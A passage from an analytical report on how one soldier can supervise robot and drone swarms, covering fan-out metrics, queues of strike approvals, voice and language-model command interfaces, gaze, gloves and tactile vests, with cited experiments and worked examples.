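To estimate fan-out, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with the share of a person's time that a single robot takes up. Suppose a robot works acceptably for 180 seconds on its own (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of attention (its interaction time). It takes up 20 of every 200 seconds, or a tenth of the operator's time, so the operator can run ten such robots. As a formula:

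Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the version that begins with 1, which stands for the first robot. While that robot runs by itself for 180 seconds, the operator can attend to nine others for 20 seconds each and return just as the first needs help again.

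In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead divide activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after an order, including any time the operator is still attending to it. If the robot in the example keeps moving while the operator attends to it, its activity time is 200 seconds and the fan-out is again 10. If it stands still, its activity time is 180 seconds and the fan-out is 9. The operator has ten robots in both cases, but in the second, one is always standing still.

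The fan-out formula changed because neglect time proved hard to measure. In the first tests, a robot started at a random place in a simulated world with a goal, and its neglect time was how long it made progress. The results were consistently too high because real users didn't leave robots alone for that long. They redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, before it got stuck. They also gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. A robot that can work alone for three minutes therefore adds little to fan-out if its operator checks it every 30 seconds.

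Interaction time also includes more than giving an order. The operator first has to decide which robot needs help, recall or find out what it was doing, and work out a solution. Olsen and Wood found that giving the command was a minor part of the total when a person had several robots, which limits how much a better glove or voice system can help by itself. If the command takes 4 of the 20 seconds and a new control halves that, fan-out rises from 10 to 11.

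The other parts tend to take longer as the swarm grows, because there are more robots to choose from and more situations to remember. If having ten robots raises the interaction time from 20 seconds to 30, fan-out falls to 7, and the operator can no longer run all ten. Software can reduce the search by pointing to the robot that most needs help. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that it may keep pointing to a robot with a broken wheel that the operator should abandon. They also expect switching to be harder in mixed teams, where the robots have different abilities.

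### The cost of waiting

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot at the moment it needs help. In practice a robot may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the interaction time:

Fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

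With 20 seconds of waiting for each interaction, the fan-out in the example falls from 10 to 1 + 180/40, or 5.5. The operator can therefore run only five robots, half as many as before, even though the robots and controls have not changed.

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in a simulated mission to destroy air defences. Each of the 12 participants, most of them officers or officer cadets, supervised four drones. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, but participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, order each drone to arm and fire. Each person did an easier session with seven plan changes and a harder one with 13.

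When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting times, their estimates of how many drones a person could handle fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. Most of the waiting time, 63 per cent in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one, came from problems that participants had not noticed, such as a drone circling because the participant had forgotten to order it to fire. Much less came from drones waiting while the participant dealt with another drone.

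The smallest reduction, 36 per cent, came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This cut the routine work, but participants still had to notice when a plan no longer fitted the situation. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. It backfired in the harder session because participants concentrated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones.

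Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission, which may have made problems easier to miss. But the experiment gives good reason to distrust any fan-out estimate based only on how long the robots can run and how quickly a person can give orders.

### Why no single number fits every task

Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person could control from one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. Sandia National Laboratories' *One Controlling Many* (2021) describes a control system for a mixed team of three to six robots. RISE's designers aimed for more than 150. Much of the difference comes from what the robots were doing and how much of it the operator had to direct.

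Neglect time depends on how well the robot has to perform. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes while they also did arithmetic or guided a second robot. After 30 seconds without attention, robots following a list of waypoints still performed at about 40 per cent of their capacity. Robots steered by joystick or given instructions for only one junction at a time were at or near zero. So at 30 seconds a waypoint robot is still within its neglect time if the mission requires 30 per cent of capacity, but not if it requires 50. More clutter and more junctions also shortened neglect time, so an operator who can run ten robots across open fields may, for example, manage only three in a ruined town.

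In a mixed team, the types of robot differ in how long they can run unattended (their neglect time) and how much attention they need. Crandall and colleagues call such a team feasible if every robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose an operator has two drones that can each run for 60 seconds and need 15 seconds of attention, and three ground robots that can each run for 180 seconds and need 25. While one drone runs unattended, the operator has to spend 15 seconds on the other drone and 75 on the ground robots. The team is not feasible, because this takes 90 seconds and the drone's neglect time is only 60.

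The test is strict because it assumes that the soldier attends to every other robot before returning to a drone. If the soldier instead returned to both drones after each ground robot, each drone would wait only 40 seconds and each ground robot 140. All five would keep working, but only if the soldier never lost their place in the sequence.

The models also treat the robots as independent, meaning that one robot cannot do another's job and its performance does not affect the others, which is not true of a swarm. In an experiment by Crandall and colleagues, 24 people each guided three robots that could collect any of three goals. They finished simple mazes in about the time the model predicted, but finished much sooner than predicted in complex mazes with robots that needed frequent instructions. Participants had spread the robots out and ignored any that had no goal nearby. When robots can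 replace one another, an operator does not need to keep all of them working.

Coordination can raise the limit much further if the operator attends to groups instead of individual robots. Suppose a group of ten needs 20 seconds of attention after every 180 seconds of work. One operator could then run ten groups, or 100 robots. But if each robot needed that much attention, a single group of ten would take up all of the operator's time. It is therefore hard to judge an operator's workload from the number of robots on the screen without also knowing how often the robots need help.

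Other assumptions make fan-out too optimistic. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the standard formula ignores false alarms and assumes the operator switches neatly from one robot to the next. Exceeding the limit can also do more harm than leaving a few robots idle. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) describes how each additional vehicle contributes less, until adding another lowers the output of the whole group. Cummings and Mitchell present even their corrected formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not a forecast.

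### A queue of strike approvals

A group order cannot remove the work of human confirmation. If a person has to judge every strike separately, that work grows with the number of targets the swarm finds. Researchers often model this person as a single server with a queue, like a shop with one till. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes such a model for someone supervising several different vehicles.

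No army has published how often its drones propose targets or how long operators take to review them, so this example uses invented figures for both. If each of 96 drones, the number that CCTV gave for one Atlas operator, proposes one target every 30 minutes, the operator receives 96/30, or 3.2, requests a minute. If a review takes 15 seconds on average, the operator can complete four a minute and is busy 80 per cent of the time.

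Even an operator who is free a fifth of the time will keep some requests waiting, because requests arrive at uneven intervals. Three may come within ten seconds and then none for a minute, and the operator cannot use that minute to review targets the drones have not yet found. The standard calculation is based on random, independent arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The average wait before a review starts is then the share of time the operator is busy divided by the spare capacity in reviews per minute, or 0.8 / (4 − 3.2), which is one minute.

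| Average review | Operator busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 53% of the time | 11 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 80% | 1 minute |
| 18 seconds | 96% | 7 minutes |
| 20 seconds | Cannot keep up | Grows without limit |

Increasing the review time from 15 to 18 seconds makes the average wait seven times as long. At 20 seconds, the operator can complete only three reviews a minute while 3.2 requests arrive, so the backlog grows by about 12 requests an hour throughout the mission.

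Even a wait of one minute matters if the target is moving. A lorry at 30 kilometres per hour covers 500 metres in that time, and a street that was empty when the drone sent its picture may have people in it when the operator looks. At 15 seconds per review, about one request in six would wait more than two minutes. The operator could ask for a new picture, but that would lengthen both the review and the queue.

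Being busy 80 per cent of the time is probably too much. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when busy more than 70 per cent of the time. If each review takes 15 seconds, the operator could supervise at most 84 drones without exceeding that level. If checking a target properly takes a minute, the maximum is 21.

A second operator taking requests from the same queue would cut the average wait from one minute to about three seconds, because both would rarely be busy at once. Sharing strike approvals between two operators may therefore make more difference than any improvement in the controls.

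A veto rule removes the delay but lets some strikes go ahead before the operator has finished reviewing them. Suppose each strike goes ahead after 30 seconds unless the operator stops it, as in the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, and the operator spends no time on strikes that have already happened. With 3.2 requests a minute and 15-second reviews, about 19 per cent of the strikes would go ahead before the operator had begun to look at them, and some of the others would go ahead during the review.

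### What the queue leaves out

Real requests are unlikely to be independent. Thirty drones may detect nothing for an hour and then all detect the same column of vehicles. If each proposes a different target at the same moment, the last request waits more than seven minutes, even if the operator was free when the column appeared. If several drones propose the same vehicle, software can combine their requests, but if it mistakenly combines requests for different vehicles, the operator could miss a second target or a civilian car.

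More elaborate simulations can include some of this. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which a single operator supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles while protecting an asset and facing several enemies at once. In the model that Hussein and Abbass describe, the operator's workload affects how long each task takes. This is more realistic than using a fixed average time, but it still requires measuring how much a tired or overloaded person slows down.

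If fatigue lengthens the average review from 15 seconds to 18 over a long shift, the average wait rises from one minute to seven, even if the battle does not change. The effect of fear is harder to model because a frightened soldier might take longer to decide, or might approve a strike in two seconds to be rid of the threat.

The calculation also assumes that reviewing targets is the operator's only job. If reviews take up 80 per cent of the operator's time, 12 seconds are left in each minute for everything else, including new orders, broken robots and messages from a commander. A soldier on foot also has to watch the street. If that takes even a quarter of each minute, the soldier can complete only three 15-second reviews a minute, too few to keep up with 3.2 requests.

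Queue length does not measure the quality of the operator's decisions. An operator who approved every target after two seconds would be busy only 11 per cent of the time, and hardly any requests would wait.

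## Experiments with voice commands

Speech lets a soldier give a swarm a detailed order without looking down or letting go of a rifle. In one test, soldiers were slower with speech than with a manual control because they had to repeat commands. Speech recognition is much better now, and language models let people speak in ordinary sentences instead of memorized phrases. But researchers have tested spoken orders to groups of robots mostly in simulation or with synthetic voices. Software can also still turn a clear sentence into the wrong command.

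### From a sentence to a robot's movement

Suppose a soldier with three ground robots and two drones says, "Search the north building, stay off the road." A microphone records the sentence, and speech recognition software turns the sound into text. A language model or a simpler program then interprets the text and fills in a structured command, a form with fixed fields that the robots' software can read:

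| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tactic | Search building |
| Place | Building 4 |
| Robots | Any suitable |
| Forbidden area | Main road |

Next, a program checks the form against constraints. For example, the library must contain the tactic, and enough robots must have charged batteries. The system reads the order back, the soldier confirms it, and the dispatcher assigns the work.

Errors can first arise when the software converts speech to text. If a soldier says "search the north building", a passing lorry may drown out "north". A soldier who is shouting or out of breath also sounds different from the calm speakers in most recordings used to train recognition software. A missing word does little harm if the system asks which building the soldier meant. It is more dangerous if the software writes "south building", because the order still makes sense and the mistake is hard to spot in the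 text.

The system can misinterpret a command even when it transcribes the speech perfectly. The soldier may call a building "north" because it is north of the squad, although it is the middle one of three on the map. If the soldier says "search there", the system needs a pointing gesture or a glance to identify the place, or it has to ask.

"Stay off the road" may or may not apply to drones flying overhead, and if the building is across the road, the ground robots cannot reach it without breaking the rule. The software could refuse, ask the soldier, or assume that a quick crossing is acceptable. Strachan, in *Team Players*, an article on spoken control of naval robots, warns that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions of this kind.

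The language model can also drop the constraint altogether by leaving the "forbidden area" field blank. The form is still a valid order to search a building, so it passes the automatic check. The soldier can catch the mistake during the read-back, but only if the system reads from the completed form. If it repeats the transcript instead, the soldier will hear "stay off the road" even though the robots never received that restriction.

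### From 30 words to free speech

*Scalability of robotic controllers* (Pettitt, Redden and Carstens, 2009) evaluated a speech-based robot controller for the US Army Research Laboratory. A synopsis on the website of the bookseller Blackwell's describes an undated test in which 21 enlisted soldiers controlled robots by speech or with a small wrist-worn mouse. The soldiers were slower with speech on a manoeuvre course at both levels of workload, which the synopsis attributes to their having to repeat commands that the system had failed to recognise.

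One of the main ways designers of early systems made speech recognition easier was to limit the vocabulary. Coote, in *Development of a Voice Control Interface for Navigating Robots*, used only 30 words to direct robots within a multi-robot system outdoors, and the software needed recordings of each user's voice. Barber, Wohleber and colleagues (2014), in *Development of a Squad Level Vocabulary for Human-Robot Interaction*, also expected a well-defined vocabulary to work better in military noise. However, soldiers must remember the permitted words under stress, and the vocabulary may not cover an instruction such as "stay off the road".

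*Field experiments using SPEAR* describes a microphone system that picks up the voice inside the ear canal, where outside noise interferes less. Officer candidates at Fort Benning used it with a PackBot, a small tracked robot for bomb disposal. They used speech alongside the hand controller, so they could do two things at once.

Unrestricted speech was harder to handle because a person or a program had to interpret it. In experiments that Marge (2019) presented for the Army Research Laboratory, a participant gave spoken orders to one remote robot. A hidden experimenter translated the orders into a restricted language, and a second experimenter drove the robot. Route Fifty's *Conversational AI eases soldier-robot teaming* (2020) describes the Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, software the laboratory was developing to let soldiers and robots talk to each other without an experimenter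 in between. Language models can now do much of the interpreting that the hidden experimenter did.

Speech recognition has improved as well, although the results depend heavily on the software. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compared software with human listeners on degraded emergency-radio speech. OpenAI's speech recognition model, *Whisper*, did better than people with one type of radio encoding and short bursts of errors. Google's speech-to-text service did worse than people in every condition.

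Background noise may matter less than it used to when the speaker is close to the microphone. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which one person spoke to a robot from about a metre away. The software got 6.7 per cent of the characters wrong in quiet conditions and 7.2 per cent with loud simulated background noise. Noise like this would probably have caused far more trouble 15 years earlier. But the test used one calm speaker indoors, so it is weak evidence of how well the software would understand a frightened operator beside a machine gun.

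An average error rate can also hide the failures that matter most. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) examined recordings of air traffic radio, on which the best model had an average word error rate of 26.8 per cent. About a quarter of the messages had an error rate of at least 40 per cent, and 9 per cent had a rate above 60 per cent. Newer models should do better on average, but a soldier would still want to know how often the system turns an order into nonsense and whether shouting makes this more likely.

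### Spoken orders to several drones

*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of spoken swarm orders. The system it describes accepts 13 actions, such as "survey" and "abort", and nine addressees (five single drones, three teams, and all drones together). The researchers generated commands, converted them to speech with 14 synthetic voices in 11 accents, and made a second copy of each recording with background noise to imitate rotors and wind. Whisper transcribed the speech, and a small language model on a local computer turned the text into a structured command.

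They ran the test with and without an instruction telling the language model to correct words that sound alike.

| Audio | Correction | Right action | Right drone or team | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 85% | 57% | 51% |
| Clean | Yes | 92% | 75% | 70% |
| Noisy | No | 76% | 51% | 42% |
| Noisy | Yes | 85% | 70% | 63% |

Even with clean audio and the correction, the system got three commands in ten at least partly wrong. It identified the action more easily than the drone, mainly because numbers and colours are short and sound like other words. Whisper wrote "too" for "two" and "read" for "red", and once turned "drone four, zoom" into "drone person". The language model could repair many of these mistakes because the wrong word made no sense in context, such as "too" after "drone". It could not do this when the wrong word also made sense, such as "south" in place of "north".

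Choosing command words that are easy to recognize is a simple way to avoid some errors. The system recognized "altitude" almost perfectly, even in noise, but often failed with "zoom". Soldiers already use code words such as "Bravo" on the radio because they are hard to confuse, and a designer could name drones and tactics in the same way. Accent is harder to design around. The system recognized American and Canadian voices well before the correction. It was less accurate with Indian and South African voices, though the correction improved those results more. Two soldiers with different accents could therefore get quite different error rates from the same equipment.

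An error that produces a status report from the wrong drone wastes a few seconds, but an unwanted "abort" ends a mission and an unwanted "land" may put a drone down among the enemy. Ameri and colleagues call these more serious errors catastrophic failures. With the correction, the rate of these failures fell from 0.41 to 0.15 in noise and from 0.32 to 0.07 in clean audio. The system also confused "abort", which brings a drone back or makes it land, with "suspend", which makes it hover, and "stop what you are doing" could mean either.

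The experiment was deliberately difficult. The team left the drone's name out of 15 per cent of commands and planned to turn 5 per cent of harmless actions into critical ones. Some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand. However, the experiment included no speech from tired or frightened people and no drone flights.

The system's rules are meant to catch many of these errors before execution. When the language model's interpretation is uncertain, the system prompts the operator to confirm or repeat the order, and it always does so for critical commands such as "abort". The experiment had no human participants, so it could not measure how often an operator would miss a wrong read-back or say yes out of habit. Frequent prompts are also a problem, because an operator who has to confirm every second order will soon stop using speech.

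### Language models in charge of the details

A language model can write a correctly formatted plan and still misunderstand the order. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) converts speech or text into a behaviour tree, a branching plan of actions and the conditions for taking them. A safety filter first rejects commands that look dangerous or irrelevant. The language model then writes the plan, and a parser checks its form and rejects any action outside an approved list.

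Majeed and Majid's best model had received extra training on about 2,000 artificial examples. On 50 new commands, the parser accepted 72 per cent of its plans when the instructions contained no worked examples and 98 per cent when they contained two. For the same model without the extra training, the figures were 0 and 94 per cent. Producing a valid plan is therefore a nearly solved problem, at least for a short list of actions in a simulator. But the parser would also accept a valid plan to search the wrong building. Majeed and Majid did not run the plans to check whether they carried out the commands, and they did not test the safety filter separately.

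In other studies, the language model also divides the work. In *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025), one language model splits an order into jobs and assigns them according to what each robot can do. A second model on each robot writes the program for its job. The test set has 22 scenarios with around 20 robots each. *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (2025) gives an example close to the needs of a mixed swarm. A drone has to map distant areas while ground robots map nearby ones, and if the team finds a barrel, a ground robot has to inspect it up close. The operator does not have to spell out these steps.

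Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation*, identify three ways in which a language model fails as a coordinator on long missions. Its record of the mission keeps getting longer, its reasoning gets worse as the number of robots and targets grows, and it stops monitoring once the robots have covered the area. Because of the last failure, a swarm ordered to watch a building may make one pass and then do nothing, which could mislead the soldier who gave the order.

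One system hands some of the robots to a conventional coordination program and uses the language model only for jobs that need careful planning. It also gives the model the age of each observation and prompts it again when something happens. In a simulated city with a spreading fire, the system rescued 98 per cent of civilians, compared with 89 per cent for the best alternative. This supports the division of labour in OFFSET, where conventional software dispatched the robots. The language model is most useful for interpreting the order and does not need to direct every robot afterwards.

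A study with "swarm" in its title may still have the user command robots one at a time. In *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025), a user commands three small wheeled robots by text, voice or manual control, but picks a robot for each command, so the effort grows with the number of robots. The reported "satisfaction" scores come from a formula, and the larger user studies have not yet been done.

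In the older army experiments, people spoke commands to one robot at a time. The newer studies use groups of robots, but mostly in simulation and without soldiers. Ameri and colleagues tested swarm orders in noise that imitated wind and rotors, but not gunfire or explosions. An army would learn much more from an experiment in which soldiers direct a real swarm by voice in battlefield noise and researchers count the orders that go wrong.

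### The Orchestrator competition

The United States is trying to turn this research into equipment. On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon's technology office announced a competition with up to $100 million in awards (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The office and its partners, the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, want software that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for air, land and sea vehicles of any make. The practical reason, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, is that commanders cannot spare a soldier for every drone.

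Companies had until 25 January to apply. Those selected had to be ready to start testing within 10 days. Testing was planned as a series of increasingly difficult rounds over six months, and any company that failed a round would be dropped. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance for applicants. A simple one is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a diagonal formation. A harder one tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for orders unless a threat crosses a certain line. If the software misses the part after "unless", the vehicles will stay where they are even when a threat crosses that line. Another sample order, which Strachan quotes, begins "Shadow that vessel", so the software has to work out which vessel the speaker means.

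The guidance also requires the software to work over an intermittent connection and to show operators whether they can still reach their vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control". This requirement is especially sensible for speech, because a spoken "understood" may come from the soldier's own computer even if the drones never received the command.

TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* reports that SpaceX and the AI company xAI entered the Pentagon's competition. OpenAI is a partner of two defence companies that the Pentagon selected, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets.

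Confining a language model to translating orders into structured commands makes sense because conventional software can then check its output, and the model cannot change the plan during an attack. But the model can still drop a constraint such as "stay off the road" when it translates an order, and it could send robots to the wrong building if nobody notices the error in the read-back. The restriction is therefore most useful if the structured command is short enough for the operator to check and the weapons need a separate approval.

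Competing products exist, but their makers have published little about error rates. Primordial Labs sells a voice interface called Anura and says it has tested voice-operated drones in the field for Army special operators. According to NextGen Defense, Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator takes spoken commands, checks the plan and assigns ground vehicles and drones to it. The day after the competition opened, the Pentagon released a video of a related experiment in which four drones attacked three simulated tanks. The software company Auterion told Breaking Defense that one person had designated the targets and left the details to the software.

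The competition has taken longer than the planned six months. On 19 November 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced that it had "advanced" the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the results will become public when the challenge is complete. The announcement includes praise for reducing operators' workload but no workload measurements. The useful results would be how many orders the software misunderstood, how many of those mistakes the operators caught, and how much noise there was.

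### Combining voice with gaze

An eye-tracking headset could resolve some of the ambiguity in speech. When a soldier looks at a house and says "search that building", the headset combines the direction of the soldier's gaze with its own position and heading to find where the line of sight meets a building on a digital map. The software then enters the building in the "place" field, ideally after highlighting it in the display so the soldier can spot a mistake.

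Small errors in direction grow with distance. At 300 metres, an error of one degree shifts the point by about 5 metres, enough to pick the wrong window. If the headset's heading is off by five degrees, the shift is 26 metres, and the swarm may search the house next door. The software also has to match the gaze to the moment when the soldier says "that", because people look at things all the time without wanting robots to go there. If the soldier has already looked back at the street by then, the swarm may go to a parked car.

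There is much less evidence on combining speech with other inputs than on speech alone. OFFSET's field exercises included an augmented-reality interface with voice. *Gesture-Based Controls for Robots* (Elliott, Hill and Barnes, 2016), an Army Research Laboratory review, describes an experiment in which 62 per cent of participants preferred gesture with gaze to gesture alone. The experimenters reported no figures on whether the robot went to the right place, so the result doesn't show whether adding gaze made control more accurate.

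In *Just Like This* (2026), an experiment with graphics software, 12 people reported finishing 17 of 36 tasks with speech alone and 25 of 36 when they could also point. The average time fell from 151 seconds to 133. This fits the common experience that some things are easier to show than to describe. But with so few people, the difference in completed tasks could be chance, and describing a shape on a screen is not the same as choosing a house.

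Headsets also need testing outdoors with people who have something else to watch. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising 5, 10 or 15 drones, took place in a quiet meeting room with only the participant and a facilitator present.

### Where speech helps and where it fails

Speech works best for orders with several parts. "Search the north building, stay off the road" takes about three seconds to say. On a touchscreen, the soldier would have to choose a tactic, select the building and mark the road as forbidden, while looking at the screen and using at least one hand. Breaking Defense makes the same argument and adds that most people talk faster than they type, especially under stress. The advantage is greater when an order includes conditions such as "unless someone comes out", which are easy to say but awkward to enter through menus.

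A patrol that is trying to hide cannot use voice commands because speaking makes noise. Soldiers also need their voices to talk to other people, and the robots must not treat a shout of "get back" to a comrade as an order. A button that switches the microphone on would prevent this, but the soldier would need a hand to press it. A special word before each order would keep both hands free, but the software could misrecognize that word too.

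Spoken replies can also burden the operator. Ameri and colleagues cite an experiment in which sound feedback helped remote pilots make decisions when their workload was low but worsened their spatial orientation when it was high. The read-back is the soldier's best protection against a dropped constraint, but it may come when the soldier is least able to listen. A small display showing the forbidden road would take less time to check, but the soldier would have to glance away from the street.

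Speech is worst for urgent corrections. In Majeed and Majid's tests, the two programs for recognizing and translating speech took an average of 4 and 5.2 seconds per command. In that time, one of the Chinese robot wolves would cover 17 to 22 metres at its top speed of 15 kilometres per hour. If the order takes three seconds to speak, the read-back three more and the confirmation one, the whole exchange takes 11 seconds with the faster program, and the wolf covers about 46 metres. Faster computers can shorten the processing, and an English speaker may not need translation, but speaking and listening still take time.

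Asking the soldier to confirm every "abort" protects the mission from a misheard word, but it also delays a soldier who has just seen a child in a doorway. A better rule would be to carry out "stop" at once and make it easy to reverse, so that ground robots halt and drones hover until the soldier decides how to proceed. Gunfire can still drown out a short word like "stop", so the soldier also needs a way to halt the swarm by hand.

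## Experiments with gloves and weapon-mounted sticks

A soldier can use a glove or a stick while hiding or under gunfire, when speech works worst. In a US Army experiment published in 2014, soldiers noticed signals from a glove faster than ordinary hand signals. But in that experiment and another published in 2018, soldiers drove a robot no better with a glove than with a game controller, and by some measures they drove it worse. Neither experiment included a stick on a rifle, and each soldier controlled only one robot at a time.

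### From a hand movement to an order

An instrumented glove contains small motion sensors. Accelerometers respond to movement and to gravity, so they can register the tilt of a still hand. Gyroscopes measure rotation, and a digital compass measures which way the hand points. Some gloves also have bend sensors along the fingers.

Software called a classifier compares the readings with stored examples of each gesture. If a soldier raises a fist and the readings are close enough to the examples of "freeze", the system sends that command. Postures like this are fairly easy to recognize because a reading from a single moment is enough. For movements, such as an arm circle, the software also has to allow for people moving at different speeds. One method, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses the recording to match the example as closely as possible. Another, the hidden Markov model, treats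 the gesture as a sequence of stages and calculates how well the readings fit that sequence. In their 2016 review of gesture control, Elliott and colleagues cite work in which time warping was as effective as hidden Markov models for a small set of gestures and took less time to prepare.

Larger sets of gestures tend to be harder to recognize. One glove in the review recognized 94 per cent of gestures from a set of 10, 91.7 per cent from a set of 12 and 86.5 per cent from a set of 14. At 86.5 per cent, about one order in seven would go wrong. But another glove, which used an open or closed fist to mark the start and end of each gesture, reached 98 per cent with 21 gestures, so a lot depends on how different the gestures are and whether the software can detect where each one starts. The review advises particular care once a soldier needs more than five to seven commands.

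Marking the start of a gesture command is important because soldiers also use their hands for other tasks. If the software checked the hand once a second and mistook an ordinary movement for a command once in every 1,000 checks, it would send 3.6 unwanted commands an hour. An activation switch could prevent most of them, but the soldier would have to press it even before an urgent order. Missed gestures can be just as dangerous, since a robot keeps going if the software misses the signal to stop.

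### Pointing at a place

With a glove that senses pointing, a soldier could indicate any visible place, which fixed gestures do not allow. A satellite receiver supplies the soldier's position and the glove's compass supplies the direction of the hand, which together give a line on a map. The system still needs the distance along that line to the place.

Software could in principle calculate the distance to the spot a soldier is pointing at from the hand's downward tilt, but small errors in the measured angle would cause large errors in the distance. A hand 1.5 metres above flat ground, pointing at a spot 50 metres away, tilts only 1.7 degrees below the horizontal. A reading one degree too high would put the spot about 120 metres away, and a reading one degree too low would put it about 32 metres away. It would usually be better for the software to follow the line to the first building on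 a digital map, as an eye-tracking headset could, or for the soldier to say the distance. A laser rangefinder would be more accurate, but the soldier would have to carry and aim it as well. The compass can also give wrong readings near steel, such as the rifle a soldier usually holds in the other hand.

Even when a device measures the pointing direction accurately, the soldier's meaning can be unclear. Elliott and colleagues distinguish pointing at an object, at a location ("through that alley") and at an area ("search that area"). The same hand movement can mean any of the three, so the soldier has to clarify the order with a word, another gesture or a circle drawn on a map. The researchers concluded in 2016 that wearable devices did not yet handle pointing well.

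### What a thumb stick can express

A thumb stick works well for indicating direction. A soldier can push it left to send a robot left, and push harder to make the robot go faster. With a menu on a display, the soldier can also move through a list of robots or tactics and click to choose one. With eight options per menu, two flicks can select any of 64 commands. A click can also answer a yes-or-no question.

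To give an order such as "search the north building, stay off the road", the soldier has to look at a map or list and use the stick to select from it. Without a display, the stick is limited to the few commands a soldier can remember, such as up for "advance", down for "come back" and a click for "halt". It might still be the best control for emergencies, because a click takes a fraction of a second and works in any amount of noise.

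Mounting the stick on the rifle lets the soldier keep both hands on the weapon, although one thumb has to leave its normal position. Designers could also put a compass on the rifle and use the barrel as a pointer, but the soldier would then have to aim a loaded weapon everywhere the robots should go, including at places with comrades or civilians.

Little is known about how the Chinese versions work. Gizmochina's *China unveils advanced robotic wolf packs built for urban warfare* (2026) describes "data gloves" that let operators control the robot wolves with gestures. The published reports do not specify how many gestures the glove recognizes or what the stick does. The stick might select a tactic for the whole pack or only steer one robot. The manufacturer's project manager mentions neither device in the interview carried by Asia News Network.

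He does say that the robots wait for a soldier's permission to fire, but a stick mounted on a rifle can be clicked by accident if it catches on a sling or a branch, or hits the ground when the soldier drops into cover. An accidental "halt" delays the robots by a few seconds, while an accidental "yes, fire" may kill somebody. Designers can reduce the risk by requiring two different actions or using a separate covered button for permission, though both make approval slower.

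Thumb sticks are familiar from game controllers, which the Army compared with gloves in both of its glove experiments. The controllers' good results suggest that a thumb stick is a sound way to steer a robot. But a game controller has more buttons, and a soldier holds it in both hands and away from the rifle, so these results cannot show how well a single stick would work for someone who is running or taking aim.

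### Signals through a vibrating vest

Elliott, Skinner and colleagues (2014) reported the first of the two experiments in *Utilizing Glove-Based Gestures and a Tactile Vest Display for Covert Communications*. Besides robot control, they tested whether a glove could replace the hand signals that soldiers use among themselves. They collected data on 31 soldiers, 12 of them bomb-disposal specialists with a lot of experience controlling robots.

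One soldier walked in front, wearing a vest with 20 small vibrating motors. Someone behind wore the glove and signalled "freeze", "rally", "double-time" or "danger area", and the vest vibrated in a different pattern for each. For comparison, the person behind also gave ordinary hand signals, which the soldier in front could see only by turning round. The soldiers did this on an obstacle course, where they climbed and crawled, and in woods, where they also had to look for hidden flags.

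| Result | Glove and vest | Hand signals |
|---|---|---|
| Signals noticed, obstacle course | 100% | 88% |
| Signals noticed, woods | 100% | 84% |
| Time to notice, obstacle course | 2.0 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Time to notice, woods | 1.9 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| Noticed signals understood, obstacle course | 87% | 95% |
| Noticed signals understood, woods | 95% | 87% |

The differences in noticing and speed were statistically significant, but the differences in understanding were not. Multiplying the rates of noticing and understanding gives a rough estimate of the share of signals that soldiers both noticed and understood. On the obstacle course, the vest barely raised this share, from 84 per cent with hand signals to 87 per cent. In the woods, it raised the share from 73 to 95 per cent. The vest seems to have helped most when the soldier in front had something else to look for. Soldiers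 also found slightly more flags with the vest, an average of 10.6 against 9.7, though this difference could be due to chance.

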